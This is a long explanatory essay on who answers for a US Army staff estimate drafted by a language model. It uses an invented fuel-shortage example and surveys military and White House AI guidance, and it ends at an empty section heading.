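# Who answers for a staff estimate drafted by a language model

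## What staff officers owe commanders and what language models now draft

A commander is the officer legally in charge of a unit, with authority to give and enforce orders. Staff officers do most of the work behind the commander's decisions. They advise the commander and prepare plans and orders, but do not hold command. They also write estimates, in which a staff section assesses a situation and gives the commander its conclusions and recommendations. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can now write estimates, and the US military has put such programs on its own network. Soldiers can die because of an error in an estimate, and officers, lawyers and scholars disagree about who should answer for it when a language model wrote the draft.

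Most published rules on staff work are American. The manuals discussed below bind only the US Army, though other Western armies divide their headquarters in much the same way.

### The commander, the staff and the forwarding officer

A brigade has a few thousand soldiers under a colonel, who cannot personally count the fuel, read every patrol report and keep track of who is in hospital. Sections of staff officers do this work. The clearest account of their job is still the U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Staff Organization and Operations*, though later manuals have replaced it. It numbers the sections: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, 5 for dealings with civilians and 6 for communications. A general has a "G" staff and a colonel or anyone more junior has an "S" staff, so the brigade's logistics officer is the S4.

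An executive officer, called the chief of staff in a general's headquarters, runs the staff. He or she sets the planning timetable, checks that staff work fits the mission and the commander's guidance, and passes information between the commander and the staff. Specialists such as the engineer and the weather officer work alongside the numbered sections, and a few people, including the chaplain and the military lawyer, deal directly with the commander.

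Staff officers often present estimates that someone else drafted. In the S4 section, a lieutenant or a sergeant may type the draft, and the major in charge takes it to the colonel. That major is the forwarding officer, the staff officer who sends a product to the commander under his or her own name, regardless of who or what drafted it. The term is not the Army's, but the arrangement is old and common. A language model is another drafter in this arrangement, but the major can't expect it to remember the next morning where a number came from, as he or she could expect of a lieutenant.

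### One running estimate, from report to decision

Staffs write some estimates once, to answer a single question, and continuously update others, called running estimates. ADP 5-0, the Army's 2019 publication on how headquarters plan and run operations, defines a running estimate as "the continuous assessment of the current situation", which staffs use to determine whether the operation "is proceeding according to the commander's intent" and whether "planned future operations are supportable".

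Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, quote that definition in a 2024 paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned (LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations). They also list what belongs in a running estimate according to FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual of 2022:

- facts
- assumptions
- the location, activity and combat power of friendly units
- the enemy's activities and capabilities
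- civil considerations
- conclusions and recommendations, with the risk that goes with them

Staff estimates are built from reports. Battalions, the units that make up a brigade, send up figures for fuel, ammunition, vehicles and casualties on a fixed schedule. *Operationalizing the Battle Staff in Garrison* (2019), a how-to article for serving officers published by The Company Leader, attributes most of the friction that brigades meet at the National Training Center, the Army's exercise ground in the Californian desert, to this reporting. It ties success to whether the reporting is on time, accurate and complete. This is one practitioner's judgement and not a measurement, but it fits how estimates work, since an estimate can be no better than what the battalions send.

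The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) advises an officer facing a blank form to start with what he or she already seems to know, such as which units are available, what state they are in and what tasks the brigade has. Much of that is in the higher headquarters' orders and in the shared picture of the battle that the operations section maintains.

In an invented example, a brigade has to take a town, and its staff is comparing two courses of action. A course of action is a possible way to carry out a mission, which the staff develops, analyses and compares with others. The northern route takes two days and the southern route takes three. The brigade burns 20,000 gallons of fuel a day, and its three battalions report holding 18,000, 21,000 and 9,000 gallons, a total of 48,000. The S4's running estimate lists those numbers as facts, along with one assumption,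 that a convoy carrying another 25,000 gallons will reach the southern route on the second morning. No convoy can reach the northern route.

The S4 reaches the conclusions by subtraction. The northern route takes 40,000 gallons of fuel and leaves 8,000 in reserve, so the fuel on hand supports it. The southern route takes 60,000, which the brigade will have only if the convoy arrives. The S4 recommends the northern route, and the colonel agrees.

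Now suppose that the second battalion really held 12,000 gallons, and that somewhere between its report and the estimate two digits changed places.

| | In the estimate | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on hand | 48,000 gallons | 39,000 gallons |
| Northern route, after two days | 8,000 left | 1,000 short |
| Southern route, after three days, if the convoy arrives | 13,000 left | 4,000 left |

The S4 should have recommended the southern route, because the brigade would run out of fuel on the northern one shortly before the end of the second day. Instead, the S4 told the colonel that the northern route was supportable with 8,000 gallons in reserve, and the colonel could not tell from the wording that this was false.

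A comparison like this is part of the military decision-making process, the US Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. The Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) lists the steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, war-gaming them, comparing them, getting the commander's approval for one, and producing orders. The commander chooses at the sixth step. If the fuel figure entered during mission analysis, four steps earlier, several staff sections have already built on it.

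In a busy headquarters, those steps can also merge with the daily meetings. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a January 2026 lessons-learned paper on divisions (the next formation up from a brigade), likens many of those meetings to steps of the process. The daily update to the commander works as a small mission analysis, a plans working group develops courses of action, another briefing supports the approval, and short daily orders carry the result to the units. On that schedule, a bad number could pass from a report into an order within a day or so.

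The colonel also can't wait until every number is certain. The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of its main manual on operations, says commanders should be comfortable with some uncertainty, because they can miss an opportunity while seeking perfect understanding. Commanders rely on the running estimate partly so that they can decide before they know everything.

### What the Army asks of an estimate, and who answers to whom

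Villanueva and colleagues criticize staffs, not machines, for showing commanders raw data, such as a combat-power percentage or a count of working vehicles, and leaving them to work out what it means. The usual templates put conclusions and recommendations at the end, where they become an afterthought, and Villanueva and colleagues want them at the front. In their example, if two, four and three make nine, the commander needs the nine. The staff should not brief the other numbers by default but must be able to produce them when asked, so that others can verify the calculation.

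The paper is professional advice, with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, and it is sensible for anyone who has to brief a tired colonel. In the fuel example, though, a colonel briefed this way sees "north is supportable" and never sees the 21,000. The safeguard is the calculations behind the answer, and it works only if someone did them. A section that asked a language model for the answer may have no calculations to show.

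The current manuals only briefly cover what happens when an estimate fails. FM 6-0, the Army's 2022 manual on command and staff organisation, warns that a staff that lets its running estimates lapse may get things wrong or leave them out, which can lead to "flawed plans or bad decisions". The Army gave almost the same warning in 1997. Both warnings cover estimates that were never made or not kept up to date, but not estimates that are current, complete in every paragraph and false. A language model can keep every heading filled in seconds, which makes missing or outdated estimates much easier to avoid, but it may make complete but false ones more common.

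The U.S. Army was more explicit in 1997 about getting the content right. A staff officer had to make sure the commander received correct and timely information. When he faced a problem, he had to "know, not guess at, the correct answer", and have the moral courage to admit it when he did not know. He had to give the commander the right information, not what he thought the commander wanted to hear, and do more than collect and pass on data. Because staff officers often write things that a superior will sign or present, he had to prepare each product "as if he were going to sign it or brief it himself".

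That last rule is about ghost-writing. The Army was telling the drafter to work as though he would sign the document himself, which gave his superior some reason to trust a draft written by someone else. A program has no name to sign and no career that a bad draft could damage. The rival views disagree, among other things, about whether the officer who uses the program's draft takes on the whole duty or part of it lapses.

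According to the old manual, "The commander is responsible for all that his staff does or fails to do." The commander could not delegate that responsibility. The Army keeps the rule today in AR 600-20, its regulation on command policy, where it covers everything the command does or fails to do, including staff work. A commander can, however, delegate authority to decide certain matters. The subordinate then answers to the commander for the use of that authority, and the commander still answers to his or her own superior for the result.

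The staff's chain of accountability was shorter. In 1997 the heads of the numbered sections were "directly accountable" to the chief of staff, or in a brigade to the executive officer. Through that officer, they were collectively accountable for all the commander's responsibilities except any area the commander chose to control personally. So if a brigade ran out of fuel, the S4 answered to the executive officer for the fuel estimate, and the colonel answered to the division's general for the brigade. Neither answered to the soldiers in the stalled vehicles. Under the manual, staff officers were expected to be loyal to soldiers, because soldiers would have to carry out whatever the commander approved.

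Under the older text, staff officers were to word a recommendation so that the commander needed only to approve or disapprove it. This saves the commander time, but it also means that the commander's only visible contribution to a decision may be one word, with all the reasoning behind it contained in work done by others.

### Signing, authenticating and concurring

Names and initials get onto military paper in several ways, and each vouches for something different.

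Commanders make an order their own by signing it. In effect, they declare that they want it carried out and have the authority to require it. Signing does not certify that every figure in the annexes is true, although commanders answer for those figures too.

The Army's order format lets an authorised representative sign the original in the commander's place and add the words "For the Commander". The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* records that this format moved into FM 5-0 in 2022, along with running estimates. By signing, the representative vouches that the commander has either approved this order or allowed the representative to approve orders of this sort. In the second case, an order can bind several thousand people before the commander has read it. Such delegation was normal well before computers could draft anything. The 1997 manual let commanders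 authorise staff officers to issue plans and orders without the commander's personal approval.

Authentication confirms to units only that an order is genuine, meaning that it came from the headquarters and matches what someone with authority approved. If the commander has not signed the original, the order carries only the commander's typed name and rank, and a staff officer authenticates it by signing beneath the word "Official". An officer can properly authenticate an order even if its plan relies on 9,000 gallons of fuel that do not exist.

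Concurrence comes earlier, while a paper is still circulating in the headquarters. The officer in charge of the paper sends it to every section it affects, and each section either concurs or gives its reasons for not concurring. In the U.S. Army's 1997 description of staff coordination, each officer considers the matter from the commander's point of view and his own, and decides what is right within his own area. So when the operations officer concurs in the S4's fuel estimate, he or she accepts that the plan works for operations. The concurrence is not a second check of the fuel figures, though five sets of initials on a document can make it look as if five people checked them.

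A running estimate may carry none of these marks. Villanueva and colleagues describe it on a screen next to the map, with a representative of each section discussing it in turn. The forwarding officer vouches for it by briefing it, or just by leaving it in the shared folder under the section's name.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday English, people use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" almost interchangeably, but doing so leads to mistakes in arguments about machine-drafted work (work that a language model wrote, in whole or in part, before a person reviewed it). Responsibility is having a duty, accountability is having to answer for how one carried it out, and liability is being open to legal punishment for failing in it.

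The second battalion had to report its fuel and did so correctly. The S4 had to produce an accurate estimate but did not. The colonel was responsible for everything the brigade did, including the estimate. These duties overlap, and the S4's responsibility for the estimate does not reduce the colonel's.

Accountability begins when someone asks for an explanation. The executive officer asks the S4 how 12,000 became 21,000, and the general asks the colonel why the brigade is sitting on a road without fuel. "The radio message was garbled, we asked for it again, and it came back garbled the same way" is a fairly good answer. "The program gave us that number" is a weaker one, because it explains where the error came from but not why nobody compared the number with the report. Even if no court is involved, the S4 may get a poor evaluation or lose the job, and the colonel may lose the command.

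Liability requires more than responsibility or accountability, so the colonel could easily be responsible and accountable for the fuel without being liable for anything. In US military law the likely charge is dereliction of duty, which means failing to perform a known duty, whether wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. A careful officer who missed a wrong digit at three in the morning probably did not commit that offence. An officer who never opened the battalions' reports is in a weaker position.

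The Army's older definitions draw a slightly different distinction. In 1997 it defined a commander's responsibility as a "legal and ethical obligation" for what the unit does, achieves and fails at, and accountability as the requirement to answer to a superior and ultimately to the American people. Because the first definition includes the word "legal", an officer can easily take the statement that the commander is responsible as a threat of court-martial, though it usually isn't one.

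The language model fits under none of the three headings. It has no duty under military law, it is not bound to answer honestly when an executive officer demands an explanation, and nobody can punish it. People or institutions therefore have to answer for the error, whatever share of it is traced to the program.

### How a language model comes to write a false figure

A language model writes text a small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a vast quantity of writing to predict the next piece, then train it further towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score well. To write, the program computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. No separate step in this process checks the sentence against the facts. In a logistics paragraph, the words "2nd Battalion holds" are very likely to be followed by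 a five-digit number. The correct number depends on a report that the program may not have received, or may have received inside a long file from which it takes the wrong line. The program tends to write a number anyway, because finished estimates seldom leave that figure blank and much of its training has scored a plausible guess above an admission of ignorance. Engineers call this hallucination, a term that also covers invented references, misquoted manuals and conclusions that do not follow from the facts given. Developers have made such errors rarer by building stronger models and by giving them the source documents, a search tool and a calculator. The remaining errors appear in the same competent prose as everything else, so they can be harder to notice than those of an exhausted lieutenant, whose bad paragraphs often read badly.

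### What the tools draft for staffs now

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini for Government. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said they could use it to do research, format documents and analyse video and imagery. Senior officials have told staff to use it, and service rules require users to check its output. The number of users is a poor guide to how many estimates a model has drafted, because it includes people who only want a politer email as well as those who want a comparison of two routes to a town.

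One documented use of generative AI is close to staff work. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that writers at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, now use generative AI to get doctrine out faster. A photograph with the article shows a major reviewing a historical vignette that came through a tool the directorate built in Army Vantage, an Army data platform. The same directorate wrote the 2022 editions of FM 5-0 and FM 6-0, so the people who write the Army's rules on estimates have started to work as the forwarding officer in the fuel example might, reviewing text that a program delivers.

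Language models are unusually well suited to drafting staff estimates because the Army has already divided the estimate into headings with an instruction under each. Under the FM 5-0 template that Villanueva and colleagues reproduce, the officer states how terrain affects the section's capabilities, describes enemy strength, lists facts and assumptions, analyses each course of action against criteria that all sections share, ranks the options using a decision matrix, and recommends the one that the section can best support. These instructions could serve as prompts with very little editing. An officer could paste in the template and the day's reports and get back an estimate with every heading filled in.

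A model's mistakes are more dangerous in some parts of a staff estimate than in others because they are harder to check. When the model condenses reports into a list of facts, anybody with the original report can find a wrong entry in a minute, if they look. When it compares routes, there may be no single document to check the answer against, and the reviewing officer would have to redo the comparison, which is the work the model was supposed to save. In 1997 the U.S. Army told its staff officers that a five-minute answer for the commander may require ten hours of staff work. It defended this partly as training, since an officer who had done the research could draw on it later in a crisis. A model can supply the answer without the officer doing that research.

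## The view that the officer who forwards a draft answers for it

The simplest answer is that the officer who forwards a machine-drafted estimate is accountable for it. On this view, a draft commits nobody to anything until an officer adopts it by signing it, briefing it or filing it under the section's name. From then on it is that officer's estimate, regardless of who or what wrote it. Staffs have long treated drafts by lieutenants and sergeants the same way.

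Officers who hold this view tend to state it briefly. Lieutenant Colonel Raymond Ragan, who commands an Army Reserve public affairs unit, taught a class on AI in April 2026. "Nothing leaves your newsroom that hasn't been personally signed off by someone," he said, as quoted in *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* (Rayno, 2026). Mike Pierce, an operations officer at the 1st Armored Division in Texas, called it "irresponsible" for the staff to assume that everything an AI system generates is accurate enough, as reported in *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge* (Moore, 2026). The National Guard Bureau has told its public affairs staff that using AI does not change their responsibility for the accuracy of what they release, according to the National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS).

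None of these people argues for the rule at length. The reasoning behind it is easier to find in the written rules for users, where the Army, the Marine Corps and the Defense Department each express the same idea in slightly different words.

### The Army's memo of June 2024

The Army's main rules on generative AI are in the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), a short memo that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed on 27 June. It covers the Army's headquarters and commands, the Army National Guard and the Army Reserve. Under the memo, "system users" have "sole responsibility for their input and acceptance of output". They are "not inherently responsible" for what a tool produces, but they are responsible for "products and decisions made with the assistance of Gen AI".

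The last two statements are consistent, though they look contradictory. A lieutenant who asks a model for a fuel summary three times may get three different summaries, because these programs can answer the same request differently. If the lieutenant deletes two of them, nobody has to answer for those two, however wrong they were. The third becomes part of a product when the lieutenant accepts it and puts it in the estimate, and from then on a person is responsible for it. The forwarding view rests on the same distinction Garciga drew, between text that a machine has produced and text that an officer has adopted. Acceptance means very little unless users can tell when a system relies on generative AI and can reject its output, and Garciga told the people who build the tools to ensure both.

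The word "sole" applies only to the input and the acceptance, so it does not reduce the commander's own responsibility for staff work.

Garciga also said that users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and should label any document made wholly or partly with AI output, using their own judgement about whether to add a citation as well. The next reader can take the label as a warning, but on the forwarding view it does not pass the risk to that reader, so a major who marks an estimate as AI-assisted and then briefs it still answers for it. The label is the same whether the model rewrote one clumsy paragraph or chose the route, so the colonel can't tell from it which figures to doubt.

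Both instructions use "should", but the sentence about products says users "are responsible". An officer who neither checks nor labels an estimate is therefore still responsible for it. It is less certain that the officer has broken an order, which could matter if anyone wanted to punish him or her.

The memo stays in force until the Army replaces it, rescinds it or writes it into a regulation, and Garciga's office must review it by 1 October each year. The Army does not appear to have replaced it. The same office issued a second memo in August 2025, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), which adds record-keeping duties but does not cancel the earlier rules.

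### The Defense Department's guidance and the Marine Corps' message

The Defense Department issued interim guidance for all the services in October 2023. It kept the text internal, but a spokesperson summarised the main points for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. According to the spokesperson, all department personnel are accountable for outcomes and decisions they reach with the help of generative AI. The department advised users to cross-check everything the tools produce and encouraged them to label documents. It also encouraged the services to publish stricter rules of their own.

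In July 2024 the department followed this with a memo on "guidelines and guardrails", and later with a toolkit. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes the toolkit as an aid for people who lead AI projects, so it has more to do with building and fielding the tools than with a major checking a draft. It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the 2023 text, but the Marine Corps was still citing it in January 2026.

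*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024) follows the Army memo closely, in places word for word, but omits the phrase "not inherently responsible". Under it, Marines are responsible "once they have accepted the output". Users are also responsible for labelling, which the Army had only recommended.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), or MARADMIN 018/26, a message to the whole service, made GenAI.mil its standard platform. Under it, all personnel are responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying any output" before they use it for official purposes, and "the user is accountable for any products derived from the system". This is broader than the Army's wording, because a "derived" product includes one that people have since rewritten, and accountability does not depend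 on whether or when the user accepted the output. The Marine Corps had not cleared GenAI.mil for classified information, so a Marine staff could not use it for an estimate built on classified reports, though the Marine Corps expected versions for more secure networks to follow.

### A lieutenant prompts, a captain edits and a major forwards

These rules are easy to apply when one officer types a request, reads the answer and sends it to the commander, but a staff section often splits the work. Suppose three officers handle the brigade's fuel estimate. A lieutenant gives the model the battalions' reports and the Army's template, and the model miscopies the second battalion's 12,000 gallons as 21,000. The lieutenant skims the draft and sends it to a captain, who tightens the prose and moves the recommendation to the top without opening the reports. The major in charge of the section reads a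 clear page and a half, notices nothing odd, and briefs the colonel that the northern route is supportable.

Anyone who holds the forwarding view would name the major. It is surprisingly hard to get that answer out of the rules.

The glossary attached to the U.S. Army's memo defines "data steward" and "use case" but not "system user". The term could mean only someone who operates the tool, which here is the lieutenant, who supplied the input and accepted the output. Under this reading, the lieutenant is responsible for an estimate that the major briefed, and the memo gives the major no duty to distrust or verify anything. The major still answers for the estimate as head of the section, under the ordinary rules of staff work. If "system user" instead means anyone who relies on the output, it includes all three officers and arguably the colonel, who made a decision with the tool's assistance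 but never saw the tool.

The memo makes commands responsible for identifying their system users, so they could settle this themselves. But Garciga's aim in requiring this was to reduce risk when commands adopt a tool. A brigade could comply by listing everyone who has an account, and the list would not show who answers for a particular fuel estimate.

If the three were Marines, each would have had to verify the draft, because each used it for an official purpose. The U.S. Marine Corps holds one person, "the user", accountable for the result, but the message does not define that term either.

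| | Lieutenant, who prompted | Captain, who edited | Major, who forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army memo, 2024: responsible for the estimate | Yes | Only on the broad reading | Only on the broad reading |
| Marine Corps message, 2026: had to verify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marine Corps message, 2026: accountable for the estimate | Yes, if "the user" is whoever prompted | Unclear | Unclear |
| Defense Department guidance, 2023, as summarised | Yes | Yes | Yes |

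The narrow reading, in which "the user" means the person who prompted the model, looks worse if the story changes slightly. Suppose the model copies the 12,000 correctly and recommends the southern route, provided that the convoy arrives. The captain cuts that condition to fit the estimate onto one page, and the colonel picks the southern route without knowing that it depends on a delivery. The edited estimate is still a product derived from the system, so the narrow reading makes the lieutenant accountable for the captain's cut. No sensible executive officer would run a staff that way. The 2023 guidance avoids this result by making everybody accountable, but an executive officer who wants an explanation still has to decide whom to ask first.

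The Army's record-keeping rules also make it easier to hold the lieutenant responsible. Since August 2025 the U.S. Army has required the owners of AI systems to keep prompts and outputs as official records that others can trace and audit. If the brigade ran out of fuel, an investigator could probably find the lieutenant's prompt, the attached reports and the wrong number in an afternoon. Those records would not show whether the captain or the major had opened the reports, so the best evidence would be about the lieutenant, who matters least under the forwarding view.

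The Defense Department has written tighter rules for other kinds of work. Under its instruction *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), public affairs staff may use generative AI for material they will release to the public only if their organisation has a plan that settles who will review and verify the output. For software, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026, under which developers and development teams both remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI. Neither instruction covers staff estimates, but either approach would help with the fuel estimate. The section could write down beforehand that the captain checks every figure against the reports, or the Army could hold the section accountable as a team, with the major answering on its behalf.

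### How much checking counts as verifying

People could agree that the major had to verify the draft and still disagree about how thoroughly. The major might read it sceptically and ask whether 21,000 gallons is plausible, which it is, since another battalion holds 18,000. The major might open the three reports and find the error in a few minutes, or redo the whole comparison of the two routes. An officer could describe any of these as distrusting and verifying, but only the first would have missed the mistake.

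In its memo, the U.S. Army asks for verification of "all outputs", which seems to be the most demanding standard. It also calls for a "robust review process" that "may include" human critical thinking, and "may" is an odd word to use if a person has to check everything. The Marine Corps tells personnel in its message to verify output in accordance with an earlier message, which announced the guidance of December 2024. In that guidance, the Marine Corps repeats the Army's instruction to distrust and verify all outputs but doesn't explain how to verify them.

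Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more specific policy that binds only the university and its parent command's schools, gives staff "personal responsibility for the outputs" of their work with AI. They must check all AI-generated content against doctrine and policy, and they may never treat AI as the only source of truth for an administrative decision. Checking against doctrine and policy would catch a misquoted manual but not the fuel error, because no manual records how much fuel the second battalion has. The press officers' instruction comes closer to what a staff section needs. Its suggested checks include whether a statement rests on an authoritative source and whether newer information has replaced it. To answer those two questions about the 21,000, a major would have had to look at the battalion's report.

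Official accounts of staff work do not settle the standard either. The 1st Armored Division's chief logistics officer told Moore that using AI for first drafts of operation orders cuts preparation time by about five days. That is one officer's estimate in an Army news story, and Moore does not say how much of those five days the staff then spends checking the drafts.

At Fort Leavenworth the standard is stricter. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine writers, told Stenson that people will review every line a model produces for accuracy, but that this works only if they "know their business". When his staff used a model to write a question for a doctrine test, it drew on an outdated manual, and the mistake came to light only because the person making the test was an expert on the subject. A less knowledgeable officer could have read the question just as carefully and approved it.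 Doctrine writers have also traditionally had deadlines years away, while a brigade's logistics section may have only until the evening briefing.

### Whether a model is like a lieutenant

One of Creed's writers, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, advises colleagues to treat the tool like "a resourceful and motivated young officer" who may not have all the information. Much of the appeal of holding the forwarding officer responsible comes from this comparison. If a model is like a lieutenant, the existing practice for lieutenants' drafts already covers the model's drafts, and the Army hardly needs a new rule.

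The comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because a lieutenant can explain why a figure may be unreliable. If the major asks why the second battalion's figure seems high, the lieutenant may admit that the radio was bad and nobody called back to confirm. A model may also give useful answers when questioned. GenAI.mil can base its answers on files the user uploads, so it may be able to point to the line it used. But if the major asks how sure it is of the number, the model generates its reply the same way it generated the number, and the reply can be just as wrong.

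After a few months, the major also knows a lieutenant's habits, such as being careful with fuel and careless with ammunition, and checks the work accordingly. A model's habits are harder to learn, partly because the same request can produce different answers and partly because the model itself may change. Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 and that the Pentagon planned to add more models. In principle the Army could learn more about a model than about any lieutenant by running it on a thousand old exercises and counting its errors, but the rules for users do not guarantee that the major will get that count.

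The threat of discipline deters lieutenants from making up figures but has no effect on a language model. Defenders of the forwarding view can reply that the risk of punishment has moved up to the major who forwards the draft, and who now has more reason to check it.

Supporters of this view can also point out that the major in the three-officer case can still question the lieutenant. The lieutenant didn't write the estimate but did put it forward, and can answer a question such as "Did you compare this with the second battalion's report?" If the lieutenant prepares the model's text as if for his or her own signature, as the Army's 1997 manual required of drafters, the major again has someone to question. If the lieutenant only pasted and skimmed the text, the major will find that out by asking one question.

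Someone who holds the view can also defend it almost as well without the comparison. If the major had found an unsigned fuel estimate on a desk and briefed it to the colonel, nobody would excuse the major on the grounds that the author was unknown and could not be questioned or disciplined. People would ask why the major had not checked it. The major's duty comes from adopting the text, whoever or whatever wrote it. What the major knows about the author affects only how much checking the text needs, which may be a little for a captain with a good record and a great deal for an anonymous page or a model.

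This reply is convincing about who has to explain the error, and it covers new tools better than the written rules do. The U.S. Marine Corps expects GenAI.mil to gain links to the Corps's own data, as well as tools for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent could assemble a running estimate overnight from the battalions' reports. Nobody would have prompted it that day, so on the narrow reading the estimate might have no user, but the major who briefed it in the morning would still have to explain any error.

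The reply also gives the major more to check for each way in which a model falls short of a lieutenant, until at some point the major is redoing the whole estimate. The view therefore relies on an officer being able to check a draft properly in much less time than it takes to write one, and a memo can't make that possible. Under this view, a major who gets the draft twenty minutes before the briefing is accountable for the fuel figure even if nobody could have verified the estimate in that time.

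## The view that commanders and the institution should answer

When a major gets a draft twenty minutes before a briefing, other people set the briefing time, chose the model and told the staff to use it. Those who think the forwarding view is unfair to the major want one of these people to answer for the wrong estimate, but they disagree about how far up the chain of command that person should be.

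On the commander-only view, only the colonel answers to people outside the brigade, and the staff answers only to the colonel. On the institutional view, whoever ordered the tool's use, chose the tool or set the deadline should answer for errors that the staff's review could not have caught. Some of those people may work in the Pentagon and not know of the brigade.

### The colonel answers for the staff

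Under the commander-only view, the old rule still applies that a commander is responsible for everything the staff does or fails to do, and people outside the unit should hold only the commander to account. When the brigade runs out of fuel, the division's general questions the colonel, not the major or the lieutenant who typed the prompt. The colonel then deals with the major inside the brigade, according to the facts.

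Holding the colonel responsible is simpler than applying the written rules for users, because it no longer matters to the general whether "the user" of the model was the lieutenant, the captain or the major. The colonel is also the only person in the brigade who can forbid using the model for fuel estimates, order a captain to check every figure or move the briefing to the evening, and having to answer for the result gives the colonel a reason to do those things.

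The drawback is that the colonel may know less about the error than anyone else involved, having been told only that the northern route was supportable. Nobody outside the brigade can see what happens there afterwards, so the colonel could protect a careless major or blame a careful one. The view can also only concern accountability, because the Army can charge a staff officer with dereliction of duty whatever the colonel tells the general.

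### What the president's memorandum covers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) appears to strongly support the view that only commanders should answer. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, and it covers AI in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other US agencies with a national security role. Under its accountability clause, "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting certain obligations at every level of command. The clause does not mention staff officers.

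The obligations are much narrower than the job titles suggest. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and they must respect civil liberties and privacy law when they use it. The colonel would answer under the clause if, for example, the brigade's intelligence section had fed American citizens' private messages into a model without legal authority. A wrong fuel figure breaches none of these rules, so the colonel still answers for the 21,000 gallons under the Army's regulation on command policy.

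Readers who know the memorandum only second-hand can easily miss this limit. The summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes commanders as "personally accountable" for the obligations, but the clause does not include the word "personally". The White House's *Fact Sheet* puts its sentence about commanders immediately after one describing a chain of command from the American people through the president to the warfighter. A colonel who read only that paragraph could reasonably conclude that commanders now answer for everything AI does.

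Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, also read the clause broadly. Their short essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, published together as *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both place accountability for military AI with commanders. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, describes commanders as responsible for ensuring that AI is used appropriately, which would cover a badly checked estimate. The principle is sensible, and he notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years, but the clause doesn't go that far. He also doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, complaining in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" even to the rights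 it lists.

The memorandum addresses accuracy in a different clause, on what the White House calls assurance. That clause requires the "national security enterprise" to assure that the AI it adopts is designed to be reliable, meaning that it performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The enterprise is the whole Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role. For wrong estimates, the memorandum therefore supports the institutional view better than the commander-only view, though it places the duty on several million people. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so the soldiers in the stalled vehicles could not sue under it.

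### The policies due in September and October

The memorandum required the Defense Secretary to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, by 3 September 2026. It also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems by the same date. As of late October 2026, neither document appears to have been published.

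The government may have issued them without publishing them. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that discusses future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The colonel in the fuel example was also in charge of the decision, but based it on a false number.

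The new weapons directive isn't public and probably has little to do with staff estimates. The governance policy could matter more, because the White House asked for it to stay close to OMB's 2025 rules for other government systems. Under those rules, an AI use is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, among other things, people's health and safety. Agencies must then test the system before using it, monitor it afterwards and provide extra human oversight. A colonel who sends several thousand soldiers up a road because of a fuel estimate is arguably making such a decision. If the new policy uses the same definition, the Army might have to test the model before an S4 section could rely on it. This is speculation about an unseen document. Trump ordered the re-establishment of the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the bodies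 that has to write the policy, a week after he gave it the job, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

A revised Department of Homeland Security directive, described in MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, gives a rough idea of what such a policy could contain. It covers national security systems, uses a similar definition of high-impact AI and requires human oversight for it. The department's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements but has to document the reasons. On the institutional view, an official who waived testing for a tool would bear some responsibility when it failed, and the documents would identify that official.

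A second batch of documents, due on 3 October, included a training curriculum, standard methods for testing AI systems and a joint strategy for managing their risks. It is unclear whether the agencies met that deadline. White House officials review the testing methods and the strategy before any publication, so agencies could have finished them on time without the public seeing them. No brigade could produce these documents for itself. A major can check one draft against three reports, but only an organisation with time and many drafts can find out how often a model miscopies a number.

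### Orders and encouragement to use the tools

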